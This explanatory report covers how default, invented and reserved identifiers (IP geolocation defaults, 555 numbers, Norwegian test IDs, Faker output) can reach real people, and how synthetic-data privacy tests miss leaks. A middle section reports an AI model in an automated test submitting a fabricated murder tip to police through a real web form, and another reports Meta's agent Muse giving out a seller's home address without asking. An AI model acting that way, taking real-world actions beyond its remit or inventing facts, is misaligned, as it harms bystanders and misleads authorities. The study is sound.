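Hill also asked a security researcher, Dave Maynor, to look for similar places, and he wrote a program that counted how many IP addresses MaxMind's public database placed at each location. The farm came first, with about ten times as many as any other place, but the list included thousands of homes. When Hill and a colleague called dozens of them, many residents said they had never had a stranger at the door. Households with high counts are therefore at risk, but they have trouble only if someone follows the data to their address.

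### The lawsuit

James and Theresa Arnold rented the farmhouse from May 2011. Within a week, sheriff's deputies came looking for a stolen truck. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the couple sued MaxMind in August 2016 for more than $75,000 in damages.

MaxMind asked the federal court in Kansas to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it had published nothing about the Arnolds and had only linked unknown IP addresses to a default location. Judge J. Thomas Marten rejected this argument in his *Memorandum and Order* of October 2016. The Arnolds had claimed false light, which means publicity that gives a highly offensive and untrue impression of someone. Marten found no legal authority requiring the publication to name its victim, and saw no reason to exempt false publicity aimed at a home.

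MaxMind also argued that the claim came too late, because Kansas has a ten-year limit and the company had chosen the default location in 2002. But the Arnolds alleged that MaxMind published an updated database every month, and Marten held that the limit would not bar claims over newer publications that repeated the error. That reasoning could matter for any system that repeatedly gives the same wrong address.

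The ruling decided only that the case could go ahead, so Marten assumed the Arnolds' account was true. In August 2017 the two sides were still arguing over which documents MaxMind had to hand over (James, 2017, *Arnold et al v. MaxMind, Inc*).

### Harm without a random draw or a name

MaxMind deliberately chose one default point in Kansas, and the harm came from how often its database returned that point. A test for randomness would have had nothing to measure, because there was only one choice. The same kind of harm can occur when a programmer types one address into a form as a placeholder, or when a model always gives the same street and number.

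The database also contained no names, so software that removes names from records would have left the coordinates in place. Those were enough to bring people to the door. Because Taylor could not move the farm, its residents had fewer ways to protect themselves than the holder of a phone number, who can block callers or get a new number.

A correct address can cause a similar visit. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's AI agent Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The agent had the right address and should have asked before sharing it, so better defaults would not have helped.

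### An empty field, an area or an uninhabited point

Leaving the location empty is the safest choice for households because it gives no one an address to visit. It is also the most accurate choice when the location is unknown. Padilla likewise argues that a geocoder's "no result" prompts someone to check, while a wrong answer presented as certain sends a driver to the wrong place.

The drawback of leaving a location blank is that some software needs a value. MaxMind planned to remove all coordinates from its free databases but dropped the plan in 2018 after customer feedback. It now leaves less precise fields empty instead. MaxMind's *GeoIP Release Notes* (2026) list several such changes. In June, for example, the company began leaving out the city more often for British mobile networks, because their users may be anywhere in the country.

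Stating only the area keeps some useful information. MaxMind knew only that those 600 million addresses were somewhere in the United States, which would have been enough to choose a language or a currency. US health privacy rules use a similar idea to protect patients. One way to anonymize records under these rules is to remove every location smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

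An area is no longer safe once software reduces it to a point. A map that receives only "United States" may still put a pin in the middle of the country. MaxMind now supplies a circle with an accuracy radius. Its *IP geolocation data* warns against using the circle to find a household, and its license forbids that use. But anyone who ignores the radius still gets a single point, the center of the circle. When network engineers discussed the Kansas case, one suggested that stating a margin of error would be better practice. DeLong (2016), in *GeoIP database issues and the real world consequences*, quotes another engineer, John Levine, who replied that "nitwits will show up at the address with guns" whatever the warnings.

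Putting a default location where no one lives protects people even from users who ignore every warning. After Hill's inquiries, MaxMind began moving its default points to the middle of bodies of water. It has since moved more than 400,000 locations to water, parks, vacant lots and similar places. MaxMind says this work will continue as new homes are built. A vacant lot is a weaker choice than the middle of a lake because someone may build on it.

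MaxMind told Hill that some customers updated their copies of the database only every few months, so the old point could stay in use for a while after the move. A point in a lake is also still false. If a suicidal person's IP address is mapped to the lake, a rescue crew could lose time searching the shore. With an empty field, the dispatcher would know at once to look for other clues.

The best choice is probably to leave the location field empty if the software allows it, then to give the area as text, and to use a point in open water only if the software requires coordinates. A chatbot that doesn't know a shop's address can likewise say so or name only the town. It shouldn't add a plausible street address, because even a random house number on a real street has a good chance of being somebody's home.

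## Numbers and identities reserved for fiction and testing

Some ranges of phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers are reserved so that they belong to nobody, just as nobody lives at a default location in the middle of a lake. A developer who uses only these ranges doesn't need to find out which identifiers are in use. Finding that out was the obstacle with Social Security numbers and street addresses.

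### Phone numbers and email addresses that nobody can hold

In the United States, the phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 in each area code remain reserved for entertainment and advertising, according to *555 Line Numbers*, a page from NANPA, the administrator of North American phone numbers. Deutsche Telekom's developer guide, *Phone Numbers*, gives (415) 555-0123 as a fictitious number in San Francisco.

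Only part of the 555 block is reserved for fiction. The phone industry began assigning the rest to information services in 1994, the year it created the guidelines for these numbers, according to ATIS's *555 NXX Line Number Reference Document* (2017). By the end of 2014, applicants held 7,446 of the 10,000 numbers for national use and a few hundred more for use in particular areas. Daily Sabah's *Wrong number* (2021) makes the common mistake of describing US numbers starting with 555 as reserved exclusively for fiction.

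Almost none of the assigned 555 numbers ever worked. The administrator had received forms reporting fewer than 100 numbers in service, and about 80 of the US forms named a carrier that had since gone out of business. The administrator took back nearly 8,000 numbers in 2015 and 2016. Apart from the reserved 100, only two numbers in the block are still in use, 555-1212 for directory assistance and 555-4334. Calls to the other 9,898 should therefore reach nobody today, but those numbers are back in the general stock and the industry could find a new use for them.

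Ofcom recommends 20 ranges for British television and radio drama, with 1,000 numbers in each. Fifteen are for named areas such as London and Leeds, one is for the rest of the country, and the others cover mobile, freephone, premium-rate and UK-wide numbers. The mobile range runs from 07700 900000 to 07700 900999. Ofcom doesn't give these numbers to phone companies because a customer who had one might get many calls after a broadcast. It has not reserved a range in every area code because it also needs enough numbers for real customers.

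For email, the internet's main standards body reserved the domains example.com, example.net and example.org in RFC 2606, published in 1999, so nobody can register them. Each domain allows a practically unlimited number of addresses, because the text before the @ sign can be almost anything. The same document reserves whole endings, including .test and .invalid, but test.com is an ordinary domain with an owner.

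### A test population with impossible birthdays

A Norwegian identity number has eleven digits: six for the date of birth, three to tell apart people born on the same day, and two check digits. Skatteetaten, the Norwegian tax authority, keeps a second population register for testing. Its *Syntetisk Folkeregister* describes a representative selection of fictional people, with simulated events, that organizations can use to test systems that depend on the real register.

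According to NHN, which runs Norway's national health network, Norwegian test identity numbers differ from real ones in the month of birth. The tax authority adds 80 to the month, and NHN adds 65 for the test people it creates itself. January becomes month 81 or 66, so no resident can have such a number, but the check digits still follow the normal rule. NHN's *Reserved Testdata API* states that the purpose is to avoid collisions with real people.

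NHN's *Test data for county and municipality reform 2024* includes the number 01662346485. Its first six digits represent 1 January of a year ending in 23, with 65 added to the month, making it 66. Both check digits are correct. If a program changed the 66 back to 01, the check digits would be wrong. If it also recalculated them, the result could be a real person's number.

These sets are large. A century has 36,525 dates of birth, with up to 1,000 combinations of the next three digits for each. The rules discard a combination if either check digit works out as 10, which happens about one time in eleven for each digit. That leaves at most

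36,525 × 1,000 × (10/11)² ≈ 30 million

numbers in each shifted set. The real set is the same size, and Norway has about 5.6 million residents, so an invented number with an ordinary month has nearly a one in five chance of belonging to one of them. Some software produces exactly these numbers. PkgStats, an index of software packages, lists a Norwegian test-data library called utallig with a warning that its random numbers may be in use and that it makes no attempt to avoid this.

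Norway's older methods used more data from real people. For companies connecting to the national vaccination register, FHI, the public health institute, took several thousand records from the population register and shuffled the names and addresses. It then kept 100 to 200 records and generated new identity numbers for them, but the addresses were still real. NHN holds that data about fully synthetic people can't identify anyone, so it is not personal data and the privacy rules for patient records do not apply.

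### Why a generator won't find the reserved numbers by luck

A US area code has 792 usable blocks of 10,000 numbers, because the first digit of a block can't be 0 or 1 and eight codes such as 911 are for special services. Of those 7.92 million numbers, 100 are reserved for fiction. A generator that picks evenly among them will produce a reserved number about once in 79,200 attempts, and has a 12% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. For British mobile numbers, the odds are about one in 800,000, because 1,000 are reserved out of about 800 million.

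Prefix completion usually makes a collision more likely, but here it can do the opposite:

| Digits fixed after the area code | Numbers left | Chance of a reserved number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 million | 1 in 79,200 |
| 555 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 555-0 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 555-01 | 100 | Certain |

Language models were trained on many 555 numbers in scripts and software manuals, so the numbers they invent are probably safer than the odds in the first row suggest, especially when a user asks for something fictional. No published study seems to have measured how much safer. The developer should therefore give the generator the whole prefix, then have ordinary software check every number before it leaves the system. A British number that starts 07700 901 differs from the reserved range by one digit and has no protection.

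A model may well keep choosing the same few numbers from the reserved range, such as 555-0123. The repetition would annoy anyone who wanted variety, but it couldn't lead to one person getting a thousand calls, as repeating Fernando's number might.

### The number on the Squid Game card

In *Squid Game*, a South Korean drama that Netflix released on 17 September 2021, people in debt receive a card with an eight-digit phone number, inviting them to play deadly children's games for money. Netflix and the production company, Siren Pictures, had deliberately left off the number's prefix. Daily Sabah reports that they did not know a phone would add it automatically when somebody dialled the other eight digits. With the prefix 010, it was a working mobile number.

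If the South Korean numbers checked for KakaoTalk accounts in 2015 were typical, a number picked at random for the card had at least a 50% chance of belonging to someone.

The holder, who had used the number for ten years, told the newspaper Money Today that calls and texts came day and night. Snopes' *Is Netflix Removing Phone Numbers That Appear in ‘Squid Game’?* puts the total at more than 4,000. That figure may come from the holder's remark in Manila Bulletin about deleting more than 4,000 phone numbers, so the true number of calls could be higher or lower. Some viewers asked to join the game, and others swore and hung up.

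The broadcaster SBS named the number's holder as Kim Gil-young, who runs a business in the south-east of the country and may be the person Money Today interviewed. Kim turned down 1 million won (about $840) in compensation and could not change numbers because clients used this one. SBS later reported an offer of up to 5 million won. A presidential candidate offered 100 million won for the number, but Korean law forbids buying or selling phone numbers.

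At least one other person, whose number differed from the one on the card only in its last digit, received countless calls from viewers who misread the card, according to Hwang in *"I'll Join Squid Game..." Thousands of Calls Flood In*. "The stress from incessant prank calls is driving me crazy," this person wrote, as Lee (2021) reports in *Netflix to edit scenes with real phone number in 'Squid Game'*.

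A reserved block gives some protection against misdialing, which a single unused number does not. Ignoring the area code, a caller can get one digit of 555-0123 wrong in 63 ways. In 36 of them the number still starts with 555, and none of those numbers is currently in use. The other 27 change the 555, and most of those could reach a subscriber.

Siren Pictures could not have picked a reserved number, because the Korean Film Council offers unused numbers to filmmakers but series made for streaming services had no access to them. By 7 October, 20 days after the release, Netflix had replaced the number with a six-digit one that did not connect, according to The Vibes (2021). A number that is too short can be as safe as a reserved one if no software completes it. Phones completed the original eight-digit number, just as a program might repair a Norwegian test number or an IBAN with impossible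 check digits.

### What test-data software does by default

The fake-data library Faker handles email addresses differently in different programming languages. As of 2025, the JavaScript version's ordinary email function put an invented name in front of a real provider's domain, such as gmail.com, so an address with a common name and a digit or two may well belong to somebody. Developers had to call a separate function, exampleEmail, to use the reserved domains. The Python version's ordinary function used the reserved domains unless the developer turned this off.

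For US phone numbers, neither version of Faker kept to 555-0100 to 555-0199 by default. The JavaScript version began both the area code and the next three digits with a digit from 2 to 9, so the results looked plausible. This rule can produce 800 area codes, but the 2.87 billion valid US numbers correspond to only about 362. If 16% to 36% of the numbers in existing area codes are live, between 7% and 16% of Faker's default numbers would be too, before counting any in Canada. A test that texted 1,000 of them could reach 70 to 160 strangers.

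Developers can avoid generating real phone numbers by using a template with a real area code, then 555-01 and two random digits. They would also be wise to stop test systems from sending any messages. Many use a tool that catches outgoing email and stores it for inspection, which protects people even when someone has copied real customer records into the test database.

Invented email domains have caused trouble. In 2008 The Washington Post reported on Chet Faliszek, a programmer in Seattle who owned donotreply.com. Companies, including banks, had used made-up addresses at that domain as the sender of their automatic emails, apparently without checking whether anyone owned it. Customers' replies and bounced emails went to Faliszek. The companies were running live systems rather than tests, but using an address at example.com would still have kept the replies from reaching a stranger.

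### A false police tip with no contact details

AI agents that use websites can enter invented details in real forms. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

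According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The tip ended with "Please contact me if this information is relevant," but the model left the name and contact fields empty. It therefore invented no phone number or email address that could have belonged to a real person.

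The fields may have been empty because of the instruction not to enter personal data, though nobody has confirmed that. If the form had required a phone number, the model might have made one up, and detectives could then have called a stranger about a murder. A reserved number would have prevented that call, but not the false tip.

The police department's system marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, and police say they heard about it on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed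 visa forms during tests. Visa forms generally ask for a name and contact details, so invented entries are more likely to match a real person's there, but this is not evidence that any did.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. For a test of form-filling, a disconnected copy of the website protects better than reserved details, because it also prevents a false report from reaching the police.

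### Where reserved identifiers fall short

Some systems won't accept reserved numbers and identities. A program that checks whether the month is between 1 and 12 will reject every Norwegian test person. If a website confirms new accounts by texting a code, nobody can complete the process with a number that isn't connected to a phone, so developers who need to test that step have to use a number they control.

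Reserved values can also make a test too easy. If every phone number in a set of artificial medical records starts with 555-01, a privacy tool could learn to spot those digits and still miss real numbers. One set of artificial medical records uses real addresses instead of addresses generated by Faker for much the same reason.

Many countries offer less choice than the United States or Britain. Deutsche Telekom also lists a range in Ireland, but researchers who created 60 fictional Swiss people for testing left out phone numbers. Where no range is reserved, the safest substitute is a number the developer rents, or one with an invalid format that phones and software won't correct.

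The phone ranges are also small. If a program picks at random from 100 numbers, a repeat is more likely than not by the thirteenth record. With Britain's 1,000 mobile numbers, it takes 38 records. Repeats cause problems when software uses the phone number to tell customers apart, as many loyalty schemes do. Using every US area code gives about 36,000 numbers, but in a database of a million customers each number would still appear about 28 times. Test email addresses and Norwegian test people don't have this problem. NHN lets a developer reserve a test person, whose record nobody else can then change.

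A number reserved for fiction or advertising may not stay reserved. Ofcom says only that it will not allocate its drama numbers "in the foreseeable future". In the United States, the ten Social Security numbers from 987-65-4320 to 987-65-4329 were for use in advertisements. The Social Security Administration never issues numbers that start with 9, but the IRS gives them to taxpayers who can't get a Social Security number. IRS rules now allow 50 to 65 as the fourth and fifth digits, among other ranges. All ten advertising numbers have 65 there, so they now have the format of a valid taxpayer number.

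No public record seems to show whether the IRS has issued any of the ten Social Security numbers reserved for advertising (987-65-4320 to 987-65-4329) as taxpayer numbers. Developers should treat them as unsafe until the IRS confirms that it skips them. Numbers that start with 000 or 666 are a better choice, since the Social Security Administration does not issue them and taxpayer numbers always start with 9. That gives two million numbers, although software that checks the format properly will reject them all.

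A reserved number doesn't help a person who needs a real one. If Meta's assistant had given Barry Smethurst 07700 900123 as the rail helpline, James Gray would not have been disturbed, but Smethurst would still have been at the station without a way to reach the train company. He might also have wasted time redialling, because a dead line can look like a fault. That delay could be dangerous for someone trying to reach a crisis line or a poison centre. A chatbot should use reserved numbers only when the user wants something fictional.

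## What synthetic-data privacy tests catch and miss

Organizations that share synthetic data usually want to know whether it reveals anything about the people whose records were used to make it. Their tests compare the synthetic records with the originals. This comparison can find copied data, but it can miss an invented phone number that belongs to someone who was never in the original data.

Suppose a shop has 2,000 customers. It trains a generator on the records of 1,000 of them, sets the other 1,000 aside and produces 1,000 artificial customers for a software supplier. Here are four of them, with phone numbers from the block reserved for fiction standing in for ordinary ones:

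| Row | Name | Birth year | Town | Phone | Plan | Where the record came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | 1958 | Dayton | 937-555-0111 | Plus | Exact copy of a real customer |
| 2 | Tom Hale | 1991 | Xenia | 937-555-0134 | Basic | Real customer, born in 1990 |
| 3 | Mia Stone | 1975 | Troy | 937-555-0162 | Plus | Invented, but the number belongs to Sam, who has never been a customer |
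| 4 | Leo Park | 1983 | Dayton | 937-555-0178 | Basic | Invented, and nobody has the number |

### Four tests on one table

The simplest test looks for exact matches between artificial and real records. Comparing whole records catches row 1. Comparing only the phone column also catches row 2, because Tom Hale's number is unchanged. Neither comparison catches row 3, because Sam's number isn't in the shop's files.

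Many companies also measure the distance to the closest record (DCR):

DCR(x) = smallest distance between x and any real record

Here x is an artificial record, and the distance can be the number of fields that differ. Row 1 has a distance of 0 and row 2 a distance of 1. Rows 3 and 4 both have a distance of 2, because among 1,000 real customers somebody will usually share an invented customer's birth year, town and plan. According to *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), the measure is meant to catch generators that only slightly alter real records, and here it does. It would have failed if the generator had also changed Tom's plan, because row 2 would then have had the same distance as the invented rows while still containing his name and phone number.

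A distance means little alone, so testers compare it with the distance to records the generator never saw. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes measuring the share of artificial records closer to a training record than to a held-out one, with ties split evenly. A share near 50% suggests that the generator learned general patterns. Rows 1 and 2 are closer to training records, but if the other 998 split evenly, the share is (2 + 499) ÷ 1,000, or 50.1%, and the table passes. Another common version compares the 5th percentile of the distances, which in a table of 1,000 is roughly the 50th-smallest distance. Two copies hardly affect it. These comparisons can detect a generator that copies many records, but they easily miss one or two copied people.

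Membership inference means guessing whether a person was in the training data. For a phone shop this may not matter much, but for a clinic it would reveal who is a patient. To test the risk to Ana, an expert trains hundreds of generators with her record and hundreds without it, then trains a classifier to tell their outputs apart. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that the classifier ranks an output made with her record above one made without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. If the generator tends to reproduce Ana's or Tom's record, this test should detect it. Sam was not in the training data, so even an attack that correctly identified this would give no warning about row 3.

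### Evidence against distance measures

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, attacked artificial versions of US census records and Texas hospital records. In each dataset, they targeted five people picked at random and five with unusual values, such as very high hospital charges. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the rate of correctly guessing that a person was in the data minus the rate of wrongly guessing it.

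The people picked at random were almost completely protected, but the attacker's advantage against one unusual hospital patient was over 99.5 percentage points with one generator. Another generator drew every column separately, which ought to break up real records, but the attacker still had an advantage of over 68 points against one person in the census data. These results show that a good average can hide almost complete exposure of one person, though ten hand-picked outliers can't show how many people are at risk.

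In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether distance measures detect this kind of leak. They combined three datasets with three older types of generator and produced more than 10,000 artificial tables. In seven of the nine combinations, every table passed all three tests: exact matches, distance to the closest record, and the ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest records. In the worst combination, 12% of tables failed, but excluding them did not meaningfully change how well the attack worked.

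All the tables the researchers attacked had passed the privacy tests. Most of the attacks targeted the 100 people in each dataset who seemed most vulnerable. In one combination, the researchers tested all 1,000 people, and the attack scored at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

They also tested two newer generators, both diffusion models, with ten tables from each. All 20 tables passed the distance test, but on most of them, an attack that used only generated data identified more than 5% of the people in the training data without wrongly identifying any of 200 people who were not in it. The average distance did not predict which tables were vulnerable. For one generator the correlation was 0.47, which would mean that tables further from the real data were easier to attack, but with only ten tables this could easily be chance.

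The most vulnerable person in the study was the only one in the census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Generators trained on that person's record produced the value in 92% of tables, and generators trained without it never did. Distance measures missed this because the country is only one of 15 fields. A phone number, like that country, is a rare value in a single column. If the shop's generator gave Ana's number to an otherwise invented customer, the record's distance would look normal, but anyone who dialled the number would reach her. Exact matching on the phone column would catch the reused number.

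In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) found that an exact copy of the held-out data passes all three tests, because the tests use that data as their standard. The shop could therefore give its supplier the unchanged records of its 1,000 held-out customers and still pass.

Ganev and De Cristofaro's main attack uses the test results. Suppose a vendor's software lets users add records to an artificial table and then reports how many of its records exactly match the training data. A user who adds Ana's record and sees the count rise knows that Ana was in the training data. This takes two queries and less than a second. By changing records one field at a time and watching the scores, they recovered between 78% and 100% of the unusual records in full, across five datasets and five types of generator.

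That attack needs repeated access to the scores. When the researchers used only one table and one set of scores, they recovered 8% to 17% of the unusual records in a small dataset, and most of their guesses were wrong. They recovered none in the other datasets. The result is strong evidence that services that show users the scores can expose real records, but much weaker evidence that a single published file can.

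### The case for simpler tests

One argument for distance measures is that they take less computing. *ReMIA* (2026), which proposes a less compute-intensive alternative to membership inference, reports that its experiments took about 882 hours of computing, about 865 of them for attacks that involve training many generators. A small company may not have the time or expertise to run such attacks.

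In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers rarely have the access to a generator that the stronger attacks require. They also tested whether privacy measures respond to a known risk by putting set proportions of real records into artificial tables, training generators to fit their data too closely, and varying the strength of differential privacy. Most measures rose and fell with the risk. Several of the researchers work for Aindo, which sells synthetic data, but a study of attacks, *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), offers some support. In that study, the combination of generator and dataset with the worst distance score was also the easiest to attack.

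Both sides can be right, because they measured different things. Distance measures change when a generator copies many records, but one person's record has little effect on the distances of 1,000 rows. The argument about access is weaker against Stadler and colleagues, whose attacker saw only one published table. That attacker still needed similar data and the software to train the same kind of generator. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organization, reports that membership inference still works when the attacker's knowledge of the data is imperfect.

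*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of thirteen privacy specialists who voted anonymously over three rounds in 2024. They agreed that nobody should use distance measures alone to report privacy. They also wanted testers to include every record, not only those they expect to be vulnerable, which is a fair criticism of attacks on hand-picked outliers. Distance and duplicate checks seem suited to the more modest role that GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* gives them as "smoke tests", or quick checks for obvious copying.

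### What European regulators ask for

The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) will replace regulators' advice from 2014 once final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Schrödinger's data*, 2026).

Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a unique record, link it to other data about the same person, or use it to infer something meaningful about one individual. Synthetic data fails the last condition if someone can query it and learn something new about a particular person in the original data. A method of identifying people can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, as long as the attacker can be confident which one. A share of 50.1% in the held-out comparison would therefore not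 be enough to show that the shop's table is anonymous.

The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference depends on a person's record by comparing two versions of the released data, one made with the record and one without it. Membership inference is based on the same comparison, so it can't flag row 3, because Sam's record was in neither version.

The draft might still catch row 3 at an earlier step. The EDPB recommends looking first for simple cases, and one of its examples of clearly non-anonymous data is a dataset containing an individual's phone number. Sam's number fits that description, but it is unclear whether the example covers a number a generator invented.

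### Differential privacy and the chance rate

Differential privacy limits the effect of each person's record by adding random noise while the generator learns. For every person and every possible output, it requires that

P(output | person included) ≤ e^ε · P(output | person excluded) + δ

P is a probability, and "output" can be any result, such as a table that contains Ana's phone number. e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can raise the probability, so a smaller value gives more protection. δ (delta) is a tiny amount by which the probability can exceed that limit.

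Suppose the generator writes 1,000 different phone numbers from a range of ten million, of which six million are live. If it had never seen Ana's record and every number were equally likely, her number would appear with a probability of 1,000 in ten million, or 1 in 10,000. With δ at one in a million, the formula gives these limits:

| Setting | Highest chance that Ana's number appears | Expected live numbers in the table |
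|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 | About 600 |
| ε = 1 | 2.7 in 10,000 | About 600 |
| ε = 5 | 148 in 10,000 | About 600 |
| No differential privacy | Could be certain | About 600 |

Ana gains a lot from this, because a generator that had memorized her record might otherwise write her number every time. The guarantee doesn't help Sam, who was never in the data. The chance that Sam's number appears is the one on the right of the formula, 1 in 10,000, and the formula doesn't limit it. If six million holders each have that chance, we would expect about 600 live numbers to appear. Even with ε and δ at zero, the guarantee would only make Ana's chance the same as if the shop had never had her record.

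A generator can satisfy the formula and still produce more phone numbers that belong to strangers after training than before. It can learn which prefixes are common, because many customers share them and no single record has much effect. When it then adds invented digits to those prefixes, more of the resulting numbers are in service.

Protection also weakens for people who appear in more than one record if the limit applies to each record separately. If Ana's number is in ten records, the multiplier becomes e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1. Multiplying that by 1 in 10,000 gives about 2.2, and since no probability can exceed 1, the formula no longer limits the risk. The journalist Rob Price, whose number appeared in about 300 articles, would have needed a limit that treated all of them as one person's data.

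Synthetic-data software can leak more than its stated privacy limit allows. Stadler and colleagues tested two programs at ε = 0.1, where the attacker's advantage should be at most e^ε − 1, or 10.5 percentage points. For two of the five unusual hospital patients, it was over 90 points. The programs had read the possible categories and the highest and lowest values directly from the real data, a step the privacy guarantee didn't cover. After the researchers fixed this, most results stayed within the limit. Ganev and De Cristofaro found a similar problem when users could see test scores that the guarantee didn't cover. Even at ε = 0.1, they recovered more than 95% of the unusual records in a small dataset.

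Pilgram and colleagues' panel considered ε informative only when it is close to zero. At ε = 1, the same formula, e^ε − 1, limits an attacker's advantage to 172 percentage points, which is uninformative because the advantage can't exceed 100. When δ is zero, a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1), gives 46 points, which still leaves room for a damaging attack.

### Realistic substitutes in medical notes

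Hospitals that share doctors' notes for research use software to remove names, addresses and phone numbers, but it always misses some. If the software replaces each number it finds with a marker such as "[PHONE]", any number it missed is easy to spot. Some hospitals therefore use realistic substitutes, called surrogates, so that a reader can't tell which details are real. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes one such system, which replaces names with other names and picks substitute addresses at random.

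*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which surrogates, or invented replacements, kept human readers from spotting about 70% of the real details left in the text. The usual method uses one surrogate for a patient throughout a document, so a single missed mention of the real name stands out. Osborne and colleagues tried switching to a new surrogate about half the time. They counted a leak when the real detail appeared too often to be explained as a surrogate. When the software missed 0.1% of details, switching reduced the share of documents with a leak from 27.1% to 0.1%. At a higher miss rate, the share fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%.

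Replacing personal details with invented ones can't hide a person whom the rest of the text identifies. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment in which software replaced the personal details in short descriptions of 20 celebrities. The language model GPT-3 could identify none of them at first, but it identified 69% with a better prompt.

Because surrogates look real, some of them belong to real people. *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) compared the surrogate details in the records of 169,964 Scottish patients with the details of real patients from the same region and found 94 matches, or 0.06%. Of these, 85 matched on sex, date of birth and postcode, and only three matched on first name, surname and date of birth.

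That rate is low because several details had to match at once. Phone numbers were not among the fields, and a phone number alone is enough to reach someone. Osborne and colleagues took their surrogates from Faker, the fake-data library whose default US phone numbers can be live. They put a notice at the top of each document saying that any match with a real person is unintentional. The notice may help the hospital in a legal dispute, but it wouldn't prevent a reader from calling a real person's number.

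Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 different phone numbers, the software misses ten, and 30% of the surrogates are working numbers. The published notes would then contain the ten real numbers and about 297 that belong to strangers. Someone looking for patients would struggle to pick out the ten, but dialling any of them would still ring a patient's phone. If the surrogates were reserved numbers, no stranger would be at risk, but the ten real numbers would stand out. For phone numbers, I think the reserved range or a plain marker is the better choice, because medical research rarely needs realistic phone numbers and the hospital can find some of the ten by searching again for anything that looks like a phone number.

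### Checking numbers against a register

Checking the data against a register of live phone numbers would catch row 3, and also rows 1 and 2 if Ana and Tom still have their numbers. How well this works depends on how complete the register is. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 numbers from a range that is 60% full, and the register lists 95% of the live ones. The check rejects 570 numbers and accepts 430, of which 30 are live. The collision rate falls from 60% to 7%.

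Few developers can get such a register, just as few can get one for Social Security numbers or US addresses. Commercial flags for inactive phone numbers fail to identify some live ones.

A register also goes out of date. Suppose a range of 10,000 numbers stays 60% full and 5% of holders give up their numbers each year. Carriers then assign about 300 of the 4,000 free numbers to new customers each year, so a number that was free when the developer checked it has a 7.5% chance of being assigned within a year and about a one-in-three chance within five years. Test data often stays in use that long, and nobody is likely to check it again.

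If a generator screens out live numbers, someone can work out which numbers are live by seeing which ones it never writes. Suppose it writes 10,000 numbers, with repeats, from a range of 1,000 in which 600 are live. Each of the 400 free numbers should appear about 25 times, so any number that never appears is almost certainly live. If users can submit their own numbers for checking, they can test each one with a single query. The Vienna researchers found WhatsApp accounts in much the same way.

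When synthetic data companies delete artificial records that match real ones, the gaps can reveal the real records. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* warns against this deletion for that reason, and the vendor MOSTLY AI makes the same argument. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, Ganev and De Cristofaro generated 100,000 artificial datasets and removed every point that was too close to a real one. The unusual real records showed up as holes, in a pattern they called "Swiss cheese".

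How much this matters depends on the list. A gap in a clinic's patient list reveals who its patients are, while a gap in a national list of phone numbers reveals only that somebody has the number, which anyone could find out by dialling it. The shop could avoid the problem by leaving the phone column out of the training data and filling it with reserved numbers afterwards.

A list of unassigned blocks of phone numbers, such as Ofcom's, is easier to get than a list of live numbers. Numbers in an unassigned block belong to nobody, and using the list reveals only public information. But Ofcom can assign a block to a phone company later, so a developer would have to keep checking the list for as long as they used the numbers.

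### Ranking the methods

For a table that contains phone numbers, I would rank the methods like this:

| Method | Against copied data | Against chance collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy with ε near zero | 1st | No effect |
| Membership inference on every record | 2nd | No effect |
| Exact matching on the phone column | 3rd | No effect |
| Distance and held-out comparisons | 4th | No effect |
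| Screening against a register | 5th | 1st |
| Realistic surrogates | 6th | Worse than a plain marker |

Differential privacy ranks first for copied data because it limits copying in advance, while membership inference only measures the risk. Exact matching ranks above distance measures because it is just as easy to run and can find a real number attached to an invented name. Screening against a register can remove Ana's number, but it leaves her name, birth year and town in the table. Surrogates rank last because they only hide the details that other software failed to remove.
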